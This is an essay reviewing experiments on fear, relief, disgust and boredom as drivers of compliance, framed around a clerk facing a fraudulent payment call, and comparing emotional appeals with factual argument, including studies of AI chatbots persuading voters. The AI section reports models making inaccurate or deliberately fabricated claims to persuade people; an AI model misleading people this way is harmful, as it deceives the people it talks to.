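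Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined which kind of efficacy information makes fear appeals more effective. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, they found an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour; they did not include attitudes. The effect was 0.35 when the message stated that the recommended action works and 0.18 when it gave no such information. Telling people they could take the action made no detectable difference.

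This is a problem for Witte's model, which requires both kinds of efficacy. But out of 84 manuscripts, Bigsby and Albarracín found only one that varied self-efficacy information on its own, so the question is still fairly open. Their 0.31 does not independently support Tannenbaum and colleagues' 0.29, because most of the studies are the same and their own search added only 15 comparisons.

Fear appeals seem to be more persuasive when they include a reason to act, namely that the recommended action works (response efficacy). This result matters for the claim that emotion can succeed where argument fails, because it suggests that frightened people still care whether what they are doing makes sense.

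Some evidence goes against this reading. In 17 comparisons the message cast doubt on whether the action would work, and the frightening version still had an effect of 0.23. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that researchers may have written their frightening messages more persuasively in general, and 17 comparisons are too few to settle the question.

### What the audiences had already decided

Most fear appeals promote something that benefits the recipient, such as a vaccination or a cancer test, whereas complying with a phishing message harms the recipient. Most audiences for fear appeals also had not decided to refuse. If someone has been meaning to see a dentist for a year and finally goes after reading an alarming leaflet, fear has helped them act on their own judgement, which is nearly the opposite of overriding it.

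The samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues that come closest to a resistant audience are those in which the message asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem. They included smokers strongly committed to smoking and people asked to give up tanning. In the 18 samples where the message mentioned death, the average effect was −0.11, with a margin of error from −0.41 to 0.18. In the six where it did not, the average was 0.48, with a margin of error from 0.00 to 0.96. These results are too uncertain to show whether fear persuades committed people. Committed smokers are also not much like the clerk, since many smokers would be glad to be persuaded.

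An experiment by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella, included in the same meta-analysis, suggests that smokers' response to frightening messages depends on more than fear. Frightening messages with little reassurance about quitting had no effect on smokers' intentions to quit (d = −0.01), while those with strong reassurance increased them (d = 0.81).

Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review from 2024, covered 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 or later. Fear appeals generally improved people's attitudes to vaccination and their intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without frightening content and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated.

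The decisive test also requires separate measures of belief and action. Only 17 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour together, and the three effects were closely related. Messages that changed people's behaviour tended to change their attitudes as well. This looks much more like ordinary persuasion than like people acting against their beliefs, although an attitude to vaccination is not quite the same as a judgement about what one ought to do.

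### Fear followed by relief

Nearly all of these studies compare a more frightened group with a less frightened one. Shen and Dillard point out in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion* (2014) that such comparisons can't show how changes in fear over time persuade an individual. Meczkowski, Dillard and Shen tracked fear within each person in *Threat appeals and persuasion* (2016). They found that people whose fear rose to a peak and then fell were more likely to change their intentions about flossing, while a flatter pattern did not predict any change. Relief may therefore be part of what persuades people.

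Dolinski and Nawrat (1998), in *"Fear-Then-Relief" Procedure for Producing Compliance*, had already tested how relief after fear affects responses to requests for help, in four field experiments and one laboratory experiment. These are especially useful here because they measured compliance rather than attitudes. In one, pedestrians crossing a road illegally in Poland heard what sounded like a police whistle, turned round and saw no police officer. When then asked to spend ten minutes filling in a questionnaire outdoors on a cold autumn day, they agreed more often than jaywalkers who had heard no whistle. In another, drivers who had parked illegally found an apparent parking ticket under the wiper that turned out to be an advertisement for hair-growth shampoo. They too became more willing to fill in a questionnaire.

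*Two for the seesaw* (Dolinski, 2011) describes a laboratory experiment that separated fear from relief. The researchers randomly assigned high school students to three groups. They told one group to expect mild electric shocks in a learning task. They told the second group the same, but then announced that a harmless dart-throwing task would replace the learning task. The third group expected darts from the start. While the students waited, a young woman asked each of them to help with a charity project for an orphanage. The relieved students were the most willing to help, and those who were still afraid agreed less often than those who had never been afraid.

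This result counts against the idea that fear makes people generally compliant. It does not refute Loewenstein's theory, because helping an orphanage would not prevent an electric shock. The experiment also suggests that the clerk might be vulnerable just after her fear passes, when she may feel she no longer needs to be careful.

Dolinski's explanation is that fear prepares people to freeze or flee. When the danger suddenly disappears, they briefly have no plan and fall back on habits such as saying yes to a polite request. To support this, he describes an experiment in which collectors asked jaywalkers for money. The collectors gave a proper reason, no reason, or an empty one, saying only that they had to collect as much money as possible. Jaywalkers who had heard no whistle rarely gave anything without a proper reason. Among those who had just been frightened and relieved, the empty reason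 was enough to increase donations.

Dolinski and other colleagues then tested whether making people think would remove the effect. A man who appeared to be blind suddenly grabbed shoppers by the shoulder as they left a shopping centre, then apologised. Of these shoppers, 53 percent agreed to fill in a questionnaire, compared with 30 percent of those he had not approached. On the bell-curve model, this is a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations, twice the average for fear appeals. But when the man also asked how long it was until a certain time, so that people had to look at their watches and work it out, only 30 percent agreed.

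A small calculation apparently undid the effect of a strong feeling, which counts against the view that reasoning is powerless against emotion. But the calculation took time, and the effect may have been fading anyway. It is also probably much easier to get a shopper who has just been startled in the street to think again than a clerk who expects to lose her job.

Argument can also add to the effect of relief. Dolinski reports that he and Katarzyna Szczucka found even more compliance when the requester immediately followed the relief with a reason to agree.

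The effect seems to vary between people. Dolinski, Dolinska and Bar-Tal (2017), in *Cognitive Structuring and Its Cognitive-Motivational Determinants as an Explanatory Framework*, had a woman approach 120 students one at a time and ask them to help organise a university anniversary. She first asked half of them whether they had lost their wallet, which made them check their pockets. The students who had this scare were more willing to help, but the scare increased the number of hours offered only among those who particularly disliked uncertainty. This difference between students was less clear in whether they agreed to help at all.

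Relief may not be the whole explanation. The woman had just tried to return a lost wallet, so she may have seemed kind. She had also started a conversation, which Dolinski lists among the known ways to increase compliance. The researchers replaced two students who had stayed calm when she mentioned the wallet, which slightly favours finding an effect. Dolinski wrote or co-wrote three of the four follow-up papers that he and his colleagues list, so a large test by an independent laboratory would be valuable.

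In some ways, these experiments come closer to the decisive test than studies of fear appeals do. Frightened and calm people received the same request, the fear was unrelated to it, and the researchers recorded what people agreed to do. But nobody had decided in advance to refuse, and the requests were harmless. Answering a questionnaire on a cold street is a nuisance, but few people would think afterwards that they had done something wrong.

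The stories that inspired the research did involve people who had refused. Dolinski cites the Polish writer Gustaw Herling-Grudziński on Soviet prisoners who would not confess under torture, but often did when a kind officer suddenly replaced the brutal one. These stories are not experiments, and confessing may have been sensible, because the prisoners had good reason to fear that the torture would resume if they didn't.

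Researchers could bring the laboratory version closer to the prisoners' situation without hurting anyone. They could ask students for something the students have good reason to refuse, such as a friend's private phone number. They could then frighten and relieve a random half of those who refuse before someone else repeats the request.

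## Experiments with disgust and boredom

Disgust is revulsion at things like rotting food, open wounds and excrement, and it makes people want to get away from whatever caused it. This suggests that disgust should make people more willing to agree to requests that distance them from the disgusting thing, and less willing to agree to requests that bring them closer to it. If the person asking is the source of the disgust, people should refuse. A payments clerk who finds a caller repulsive can get away from him by hanging up, so disgust should make her pay only if paying seems to be the way to end the call.

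### Disgusting messages

*How Disgust Enhances the Effectiveness of Fear Appeals* (Andrea Morales, Eugenia Wu and Gavan Fitzsimons, 2012) provides the main evidence that disgust can increase compliance. In four studies, the researchers compared messages that were only frightening with messages that were also disgusting. One set of messages warned students about methamphetamine, and the disgusting version showed a young user with sores on his face. Adding disgust made the messages more persuasive on measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The researchers attributed this to the strong and immediate urge to avoid something disgusting. Following a drug warning is a way to act on that urge, since it means staying away from the drug.

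Two online experiments from 2015 suggest that extra disgust may add little even to this kind of request. The researchers randomly assigned 1,045 smokers and non-smokers to anti-smoking advertisements that were either very or moderately disgusting, but about equally frightening. The more disgusting advertisements did not make smokers more motivated to quit or non-smokers more motivated never to start. A difference in implicit attitudes, measured with a reaction-time test, appeared in the first experiment but not in the second.

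These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Morales and colleagues, who compared disgusting messages with merely frightening ones. A little disgust may help, while adding more may make no further difference. The sample also included only about 270 smokers among its 1,045 participants, too few to rule out a small effect on smokers' motivation to quit.

Very unpleasant messages may also be harder to take in. In *Motivated processing of fear appeal and disgust images in televised anti-tobacco ads*, viewers rated ads high in both fear and disgust as the most unpleasant and arousing, but had worse recognition memory for them.

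Robin Nabi's 1998 experiment, *The effect of disgust‐eliciting visuals on attitudes toward animal experimentation*, tested a message meant to make people accept something disgusting. Nabi showed 134 college students a video that defended animal experiments by presenting opponents' arguments and then rebutting them. Images of animal experiments accompanied the opponents' arguments, and were more disgusting in some versions of the video than in others. According to Faunalytics' summary, *The Effect Of Disgust-Inducing Visuals On Attitudes Toward Animal Experimentation*, the gruesome images reduced support for animal experiments.

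This fits the prediction, but the images may also have worked as evidence. Someone who had never thought about what happens in an animal laboratory learned something from them that supported the opponents' side. The same problem affects *Eating with Our Eyes (Closed)*, which found that pictures reminding people that meat comes from animals made them less willing to eat it. The researchers traced this partly to disgust, but also to empathy and distress.

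A better test would keep the disgusting material the same and change only the request. For example, researchers could show everyone the same pictures of a filthy kitchen, then ask half of them to support closing the restaurant and the other half to eat there. Most studies have varied the disgust and kept the request the same, so the evidence for the prediction comes largely from comparing studies that also differ in other ways.

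### Giving in order to escape

A picture of a sick child in a charity appeal may disgust viewers, but the child is also the person who needs help. Viewers might turn away, or they might give money so they can stop thinking about the picture.

C. Daniel Batson and colleagues tested this second possibility in 1981, using distress rather than disgust. Each participant watched a young woman called Elaine, who was acting, appear to suffer painful electric shocks. The researchers then offered the participant the chance to take her place. Some participants could leave after watching two of the ten rounds of shocks, while others would have to watch all ten. To vary empathy, the researchers told some participants that Elaine was similar to them and others that she was not.

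| | Free to leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Told that Elaine was different from them | 2 of 11 took her place | 7 of 11 took her place |
| Told that Elaine was similar to them | 10 of 11 took her place | 9 of 11 took her place |

The groups were very small, but the top row fits an escape explanation. Among people who felt little for Elaine, a majority agreed to a demanding request only when refusing would not end their own discomfort. The clerk can end an unpleasant call by hanging up, but hanging up won't end her fear if she believes the company will miss payroll. A caller's story can therefore matter more than how unpleasant he is, because it determines whether refusing would bring relief.

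People can also expect a feeling to last after they leave the situation. Kemp (2022), in *Empathy or Escape?*, describes an earlier experiment on people who had learned about someone in need. The researchers told some of them that a training technique would make the memory permanent, and others that the technique would erase it. Those who expected to remember the person were more likely to help. Disgusting things are particularly memorable, so Kemp proposed that a disgusting appeal would both reduce giving by lowering empathy and increase it by making people expect the appeal to be hard to forget.

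To test this, Kemp randomly assigned 495 American adults to appeals about neglected tropical diseases. Everyone read the same text, but the pictures showed either children with parasites, sores and deformities or healthy, happy children. Each participant had received an extra $5, which they believed was payment for additional questions, and could give any amount of it to a real charity. Some decided immediately and others three days later.

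| | Disgusting pictures | Healthy children |
|---|---|---|
| Considered the issue further (1–11) | 7.62 | 8.64 |
| Empathy straight afterwards (1–7) | 4.79 | 5.06 |
| Expected difficulty forgetting (1–9) | 6.72 | 5.40 |
| Average gift, asked immediately | $1.50 | $1.39 |
| Empathy three days later (1–7) | 4.43 | 3.67 |
| Average gift, asked three days later | $1.17 | $0.99 |

The pictures changed how people felt but had no detectable effect on how much they gave. The difference in immediate gifts is about d = 0.06, with a margin of error of very roughly −0.2 to 0.3. Of the people Kemp asked immediately, about half gave nothing.

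Kemp's analysis suggests that the disgusting pictures increased immediate gifts by about 25 cents because participants expected the appeal to be hard to forget. But Kemp randomly assigned only the pictures, not how memorable people found them. Participants who cared more about sick children may have expected to think about them more and also given more. Kemp also asked how memorable the appeal was, rather than whether people wanted to get it out of their minds. Someone who expects to remember an appeal and donates may be acting on their values.

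Disgusting appeals did less well in earlier studies. Kemp reports that Anthony Allred and Clinton Amos found in 2018 that a disgusting appeal increased empathy but lowered people's intentions to give. Eugene Chan and Felix Septianto repeatedly found in 2022 that disgust lowered empathy. They also found that it increased donations when the appeal was about the donor's own risk, such as a cancer foundation's reminder that donors might get cancer themselves. This comes fairly close to the cleaner test, because disgust had different effects on different requests and helped when giving seemed to offer people protection.

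Kemp may have found no drop in giving because the study compared disgusting pictures with cheerful ones, whereas the other researchers compared them with less disgusting versions of similar pictures. A picture of a smiling child may give people little reason to donate to a medical charity, which would have made the disgusting appeal look better by comparison.

### Disgust from an unrelated source

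In all these experiments, the disgust came with information about the decision. Psychologists have avoided this problem by using incidental disgust, such as disgust at a bad smell in the room, to test whether disgust changes moral judgements.

This question became important because many psychologists now believe that feeling, rather than reasoning, drives most moral judgement. In Jonathan Haidt's influential 2001 model, people immediately feel that something is wrong and mostly use reasoning to justify that feeling afterwards. This resembles the idea that some feelings don't come from reasoning and that argument cannot remove them.

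Schnall, Haidt and colleagues seemed to confirm the power of such feelings in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008). In four experiments, they disgusted people with a foul spray, a filthy workspace, a memory of something revolting, or a film scene in which a drug addict searches a dirty toilet. The disgusted people judged various kinds of wrongdoing more harshly, but in the last three experiments this happened only among those who were highly attentive to their bodily sensations.

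In a pilot study, the same researchers had people put their arms into a gooey substance, which had no effect on their judgements. They suggested that people discounted the disgust because its source was too obvious, much as people on the telephone discounted a mood once they had noticed the weather. If so, strong disgust may affect judgement less than mild disgust, because its source is easier to identify.

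*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 studies of this kind, 19 of them unpublished. The average effect was d = 0.11 (margin of error 0.04 to 0.19), meaning the average disgusted person judged more harshly than about 54 percent of people in the comparison groups. The average was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. When Landy and Goodwin used a statistical method to fill in studies that seemed to be missing from the published literature, the average fell to −0.01. Such corrections are rough because they depend on guesses about what the missing studies would have found.

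Most of the individual studies were also far too small to detect an effect of this size. For a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d, each of its two groups needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

people. With d = 0.11, that is roughly 1,300 in each group, or 2,600 in total. The studies that Landy and Goodwin collected had an average of about 100.

They also suspect that even 0.11 is too high. People who watch an addict dig through a toilet may disapprove of him, and people who have to sit at a filthy desk may be angry with the experimenter. Either reaction, rather than disgust, could make them judge the next thing more harshly.

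Disgusting tastes and smells were an apparent exception. They had a larger effect than pictures or memories, partly because of a 2011 experiment by Kendall Eskine and colleagues with only 57 people. Those who drank a bitter herbal tonic judged wrongdoing much more harshly than those who drank water (d = 1.09) or fruit punch (d = 1.22). The drink was also a very obvious source of disgust, which counts against the idea that people discount disgust when they know its source.

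Eleven research teams then repeated this experiment with 1,137 people. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, report average harshness ratings, out of 100, of 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after fruit punch. Participants found the bitter drink disgusting, rating it 5.8 out of 7, but it made them no harsher than the pleasant, sweet punch did. One analysis found a significant difference between the bitter drink and water, but because the punch had much the same effect, the researchers suggest that drinking anything with a flavour may explain it.

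People who are easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of r = 0.23 across studies with a total of 72,443 people. But the studies measured people's sensitivity to disgust rather than assigning it, so the correlation doesn't show that disgust causes harsher judgment. Landy and Goodwin point out that strict people may notice more disgusting things, since body odour and dog mess on the pavement often result from somebody breaking a social rule.

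Even if unrelated disgust did make people judge more harshly, it would presumably strengthen a refusal, because a clerk who thinks it wrong to skip the ring-back would think it even more wrong. Landy and Goodwin describe two experiments from 2010 that used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. Disgusted players rejected more unfair offers, even though rejecting them cost money. In one of the two experiments, disgust had no effect when players believed that a computer had made the offer.

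Disgust would be more useful to a manipulator if it made people behave less ethically rather than judge others more harshly. Winterich, Mittal and Morales reported in 2014 that it has this effect. However, in *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, Kugler, Noussair and Hatch repeated three of the 2014 studies with 1,239 people and found no effect in any of them.

Reasons also seem to matter when disgust is part of a moral problem. In 2011, Edward Royzman, Goodwin and Robert Leeman asked people about dilemmas in which someone had to commit incest to prevent serious harm. According to Landy and Goodwin's summary, people's beliefs about which choice would do less harm predicted their judgements better than their disgust or sympathy did. But participants only had to say what was right, and someone could give the same answer and still be unable to act on it.

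### Boredom and electric shocks

People are bored when they want to do something engaging but can't. Boredom is usually less intense than fear or disgust, and there is rarely a single thing the bored person wants to get away from. They want something else to happen, and several experiments suggest that this can include pain.

Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported the best-known of these experiments in *Just think* (2014). They first gave each participant a sample electric shock and asked how much of an imaginary $5 they would pay to avoid another. Participants then spent 15 minutes alone in a room with nothing to do but think, and with a button that would deliver the same shock. Among the 42 who had said they would pay something, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once, including one man who pressed it 190 times.

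On its face, this result looks more like emotional override than anything in the research on fear appeals. The participants knew what the shock felt like and had said they didn't want another, yet 43 percent gave themselves one within 15 minutes.

But saying you would pay to avoid a shock is different from deciding never to press the button. The money was imaginary, and many of those who pressed did so only once or twice. They could easily have been curious about whether the shock was as bad as they remembered. The researchers had also told them about the button, which may have felt like an invitation to press it. Kieran Fox and colleagues replied that participants in Wilson's wider set of studies had mostly rated their time alone near the middle of the scale, so it may not have been very unpleasant. There was also no comparison group with something interesting to do, so nobody knows how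 many people would have pressed the button even if they weren't bored.

Two later papers provide that comparison. In *Eating and inflicting pain out of boredom* (2015), Remco Havermans and colleagues had people watch a documentary on one occasion and the same short clip repeatedly for an hour on another. Participants could eat chocolate while they watched in one experiment and give themselves shocks in a second. They ate more chocolate and gave themselves more shocks during the repeated clip.

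In *Self-inflicted pain out of boredom* (2016), Chantal Nederkoorn and colleagues randomly assigned 69 people to a boring, sad or neutral film. People who watched the boring film gave themselves more electric shocks, and stronger ones, than people who watched the neutral film. The sad film had no such effect, which suggests that feeling bad is not enough to make people shock themselves more. The bored participants apparently did so to break the monotony.

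This matches Loewenstein's theory of visceral factors, in which a feeling increases the appeal of whatever would relieve it. The chocolate result suggests that bored people took whatever stimulation was available, rather than looking for pain in particular.

Boredom can also lead people to do things that seem cruel. Stefan Pfattheicher and colleagues (2021), in *On the relation of boredom and sadistic aggression*, gave 129 people three named maggots and a coffee grinder that, unknown to the participants, did not harm the maggots. While watching a film, participants could put the maggots through the grinder. Twelve of the 67 who watched a very dull film did so, compared with one of the 62 who watched an interesting one.

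The difference is large (18 percent against 2 percent), and most people would disapprove of the behaviour. But more than four-fifths of the bored participants left the maggots alone, and nobody recorded whether those who used the grinder thought it was wrong. In other studies in the same paper, boredom made people in general more cruel only when they had nothing else to do. When they had a harmless alternative, boredom increased cruelty mainly among those who already tended to enjoy it. The clerk nearly always has a harmless alternative, such as hanging up.

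Aylin Kılıç, Wijnand van Tilburg and Eric Igou reported in 2020 that boredom increased risk-taking, and Shane Bench and Heather Lench reported in 2019 that it made people seek out new experiences, even unpleasant ones. A bored accounts clerk might therefore find an odd request more interesting than she should. She might just as easily enjoy investigating it, since looking into a suspected fraud would probably also relieve her boredom.

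### Requests to bored people

No published experiment appears to have tested whether boredom makes people more likely to grant a request, let alone one they had already decided to refuse. In the shock experiments, nobody asked the participants to press the button, and pressing it relieved their boredom directly. Agreeing to a tedious caller's request relieves boredom only if it ends the call sooner than refusing would.

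If the caller rings back after every refusal, the clerk may start to see paying as the only way to get any peace, just as someone may approve a login prompt to stop repeated ones. Agreeing can then be sensible, because the clerk accepts a small loss to avoid a long nuisance. The tedium would override the clerk's decision only if the clerk paid while still thinking that the payment mattered more than the nuisance. An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving everyone the same dull task and letting a random half end it by refusing a request, while the other half could end it only by agreeing.

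Research on repeated messages suggests that tedium can make people less willing to agree. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published experiments in 1979 in which students heard the same message one, three or five times. Agreement rose at first, as the students had more opportunity to consider the arguments, and then fell. By the fifth time, they were producing more objections, which Cacioppo and Petty attributed partly to tedium. However, the students could not end the repetition by agreeing, and they were giving opinions rather than granting a request.

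Boredom may also make some requests more attractive because bored people want to do something meaningful. Van Tilburg and Igou proposed this explanation in 2017, when they reported that boredom increased people's intentions to help others. This effect would help a charity more than a caller who wants a routine payment, unless the caller could persuade the clerk that she was rescuing the company. Again, the study measured intentions rather than actions, and the participants had not already refused to help.

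People do agree to things to get past something dull. In *The biggest lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for a fictitious social network. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. Nearly all accepted terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment, and very few mentioned noticing this. Boredom is a likely reason they didn't read the terms, but habit or a reasonable guess that nobody would enforce them could also explain it. None of these students had to overcome a decision to refuse, because most didn't know what they were agreeing to.

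## Emotional appeals compared with rational argument

Most experiments on fear, disgust and boredom compare people who feel the emotion more strongly with people who feel it less. Even where the emotion made a difference, as in the average effect of 0.29 for fear appeals, a calm message with better reasons might have worked just as well. Researchers have to compare emotional appeals directly with rational arguments to find out whether emotion can succeed where argument fails.

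### Advertising and health messages

*A Comparative and Cumulative Meta-Analysis of Advertising Appeals* (Hornik and Miniero, 2010) pooled 703 articles with 142,443 participants and found that emotional appeals had much larger effects than rational ones. Fear, humour and sex counted as emotional appeals, while rational appeals were advertisements that compare a product with its rivals, describe what buyers stand to gain or lose, or present one or both sides of a case. *Advertising appeals, moderators, and impact on persuasion* (Hornik, Ofir and Rachamim, 2017), a later review of about 1,200 reports, found that emotional appeals, led by sex and humour, seemed to work better than fear or rational appeals.

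The two most effective appeals in this ranking are pleasant, which fits poorly with the idea that unpleasant feelings wear down a refusal. A funny advertisement for crisps also rarely has a refusal to override, since hardly anyone has decided never to buy crisps.

The comparison is also indirect. Hornik and Miniero note that most published studies compared an advertisement that used one kind of appeal with one that didn't. If humour does well in one set of studies and product comparisons do badly in another, the products or audiences may explain the difference. Some appeals are also hard to classify as rational or emotional. "Switch now or lose £200 a year" gives a reason, but it may also cause alarm.

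Ng, See and Cheung, in *The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes*, compared the two kinds of appeal directly, using only studies in which each participant received either an emotional appeal or a factual one. Across 133 samples and 29,338 people in 22 countries, emotional appeals were more persuasive by d = 0.105 (margin of error 0.03 to 0.18). If 5 percent of people would grant a request after a factual appeal, the bell-curve model used for fear appeals predicts that about 6 percent would grant it after an emotional one.

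Results varied a great deal around this average. Ng and colleagues estimate that the true difference in a similar study could be anywhere from −0.66 to 0.87. Their analysis implies that true differences have a standard deviation of about 0.38. If they follow a bell curve, the share of settings in which facts do better is

Φ((0 − 0.105) / 0.38) ≈ 0.39

so facts would win about two times in five. Part of the variation followed culture. Emotional appeals had an advantage of 0.19 in relatively collectivist societies, but in relatively individualist ones there was almost no difference (−0.03).

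The feelings in these studies were often mild. Ng and colleagues give the word "optimism!" and pictures of smiling faces as examples of emotional appeals, and scientific diagrams as an example of factual ones. A small average difference between such messages is little evidence of how terror would affect people.

### Stories and statistics

A story about one person usually arouses more emotion than a statistic about thousands. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers on which of the two is more persuasive. Stories were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for example because the threat was severe or the issue affected them personally. Statistics worked better when the threat was slight or the issue affected somebody else.

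Three of the same researchers had already tested this idea directly in *Involved but Inaccurate* (Freling, Saini and Yang, 2014). They asked 293 people to choose between two car insurance policies for a long trip abroad. Customer satisfaction ratings favoured one policy, and a colleague's experience favoured the other. People relied more on the colleague's story when the researchers raised the stakes by making them feel vulnerable, and less when the researchers made them more involved without making them feel vulnerable.

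Feeling vulnerable made these decisions worse, because a person's own risk does not affect which policy is better. But participants still had reasons for their choice, since the colleague's experience was evidence, though weaker than the ratings. Emotion changed how much weight they gave it. Fear might likewise lead the payments clerk to give more weight to the caller's vivid account of a missed payroll than to her knowledge that many such calls are fraudulent. In that case, fear would have changed her judgement, and she would not be acting against it. Her employer could use the same effect in training by telling her about a clerk who skipped the ring-back and lost the firm a large sum of money.

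### Attitudes built on feeling and attitudes built on facts

The results may be mixed partly because people hold their attitudes for different reasons. In 1999, Leandre Fabrigar and Richard Petty reported that emotional appeals work better on attitudes based on feeling, and factual appeals work better on attitudes based on facts. Psychologists call this matching. According to Ng and colleagues, people may find a matching appeal more relevant, and they remember it more accurately.

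Suppose the clerk refuses because she understands that fraudsters impersonate directors. If appeals work best when they match the basis of an attitude, a plausible false fact is more likely to change her mind than a frightening tone of voice. A clerk who refuses only because she fears being blamed for a mistake may be easier to sway by making her more afraid of something else. This is an extrapolation, since Fabrigar and Petty studied attitudes rather than refusals.

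However, Ng and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can use their own emotions to argue back, and so resist emotional messages better than factual ones. For example, someone angry about fraud may be harder to frighten than someone who has only read the policy on it.

### What persuades people in conversations with AI

AI systems have made it much easier to compare strategies, because researchers can randomly assign one for the system to use in thousands of conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

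The researchers told the models to follow one of eight strategies:

- give facts and evidence
- tell stories
- appeal to the person's moral values
- draw out the person's views before arguing
- point out that other people agree
- use techniques from parliamentary debates
- choose freely among all of these
- simply be as persuasive as possible.

Facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for models with no particular strategy. Appealing to moral values and drawing out people's views both did worse than having no strategy.

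| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a single written message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |
| Facts and evidence instead of no particular strategy | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.59 |
| The next-best strategy instead of no particular strategy | 1.37 |
| Information about the person, so the model could tailor its case | 0.43 |

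Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions. However, the researchers randomized the strategy, not the number of claims, so something else about fact-heavy conversations may have contributed. The experiment is good evidence that facts persuade people more than stories and moral appeals do on political questions, but it did not test a purely emotional strategy or any attempt to frighten or disgust people.

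Hause Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about elections in a paper published in Nature in December 2025. As Vargiu and Nai (2025) explain in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI system that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to a press release republished by The Good Men Project, the pro-Harris system moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump system moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

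Lin and colleagues analysed 27 strategies that the systems used. Giving factual information was among the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive. This is weak evidence that emotion persuades less than facts, because the researchers had instructed the systems to be respectful and factual, which left little room for a skilful emotional appeal. In a better test, they stopped a system from using facts and evidence. Its persuasive effect fell by more than half, according to Petrova (2025) in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. The remaining effect may not have come from emotion, since politeness or being listened to could also persuade.

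These voters were somewhat on their guard, because they knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). They also resemble someone with a settled refusal more closely than anyone else in these experiments, because many had already decided whom to vote against. According to *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (Science News), the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote, but made them feel a little warmer towards a candidate they still meant to reject.

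### Whether the facts work as reasons

A list of facts can persuade people without giving them a good reason, especially if some of the facts are false. Its success therefore doesn't show that rational argument persuades better than emotional appeals.

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an automated check rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate. The models were less accurate when told to focus on information. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under other strategies. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 papers, told Science News that a system that needs many facts eventually runs out of good ones. Inaccurate claims do not seem to explain why GPT-4o was persuasive, though, because another model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make facts up.

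A follow-up study suggests that the number of claims matters more than their accuracy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 conversations in which AI systems competed with human persuaders, including world champion debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones (R² of 0.89 against 0.75, where 1 is perfect prediction). When the researchers made an AI system write as briefly and slowly as a human, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over specially coached debaters disappeared.

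Participants were barely more likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (correlation 0.05).

Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for the effect of quantity. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. People may also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong, in which case the facts would work as a cue, much as an impressive title does. The systems' long, rapid messages may also have left people less time to think of objections.

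To narrow this down, the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. Opinions that people form without much scrutiny should fade faster, so if the AI systems had simply overwhelmed people, their effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. The AI effect did not fade proportionally faster. It fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4. But the remaining human effect is too close to zero, with a margin of error from −1.1 to 1.9, to establish which faded faster.

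Whatever the mechanism, the experiment suggests that argument can persuade people who disagree. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to different groups of human persuaders. The human persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening in 71 percent of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, although the persuaders chose their own approach.

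### When the goal is action

Actions matter as well as opinions, since the clerk could keep her opinion and still release the money. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this problem than the other AI experiments. The researchers randomly assigned AI systems to different strategies, one of them emotional, and counted how many people then signed a real petition with their name and email address.

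The researchers chose the strategies for their ability to produce action. The strategies included stirring up emotion, helping people plan how to act, getting them to agree to small steps first, and giving facts about what signing would achieve. One strategy combined all the others. Participants' ratings of their conversations suggest that the individual strategies mostly had the psychological effects the researchers intended.

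Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change people's opinions of a petition but the worst way to get them to sign it. Facts still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points over a neutral conversation. The combined strategy raised it by 23.7, planning by 21.2 and small steps by 20.6. The emotional strategy ranked below these three, so it raised signing by between 16.2 and 20.6 points, at most 4.4 points more than facts did.

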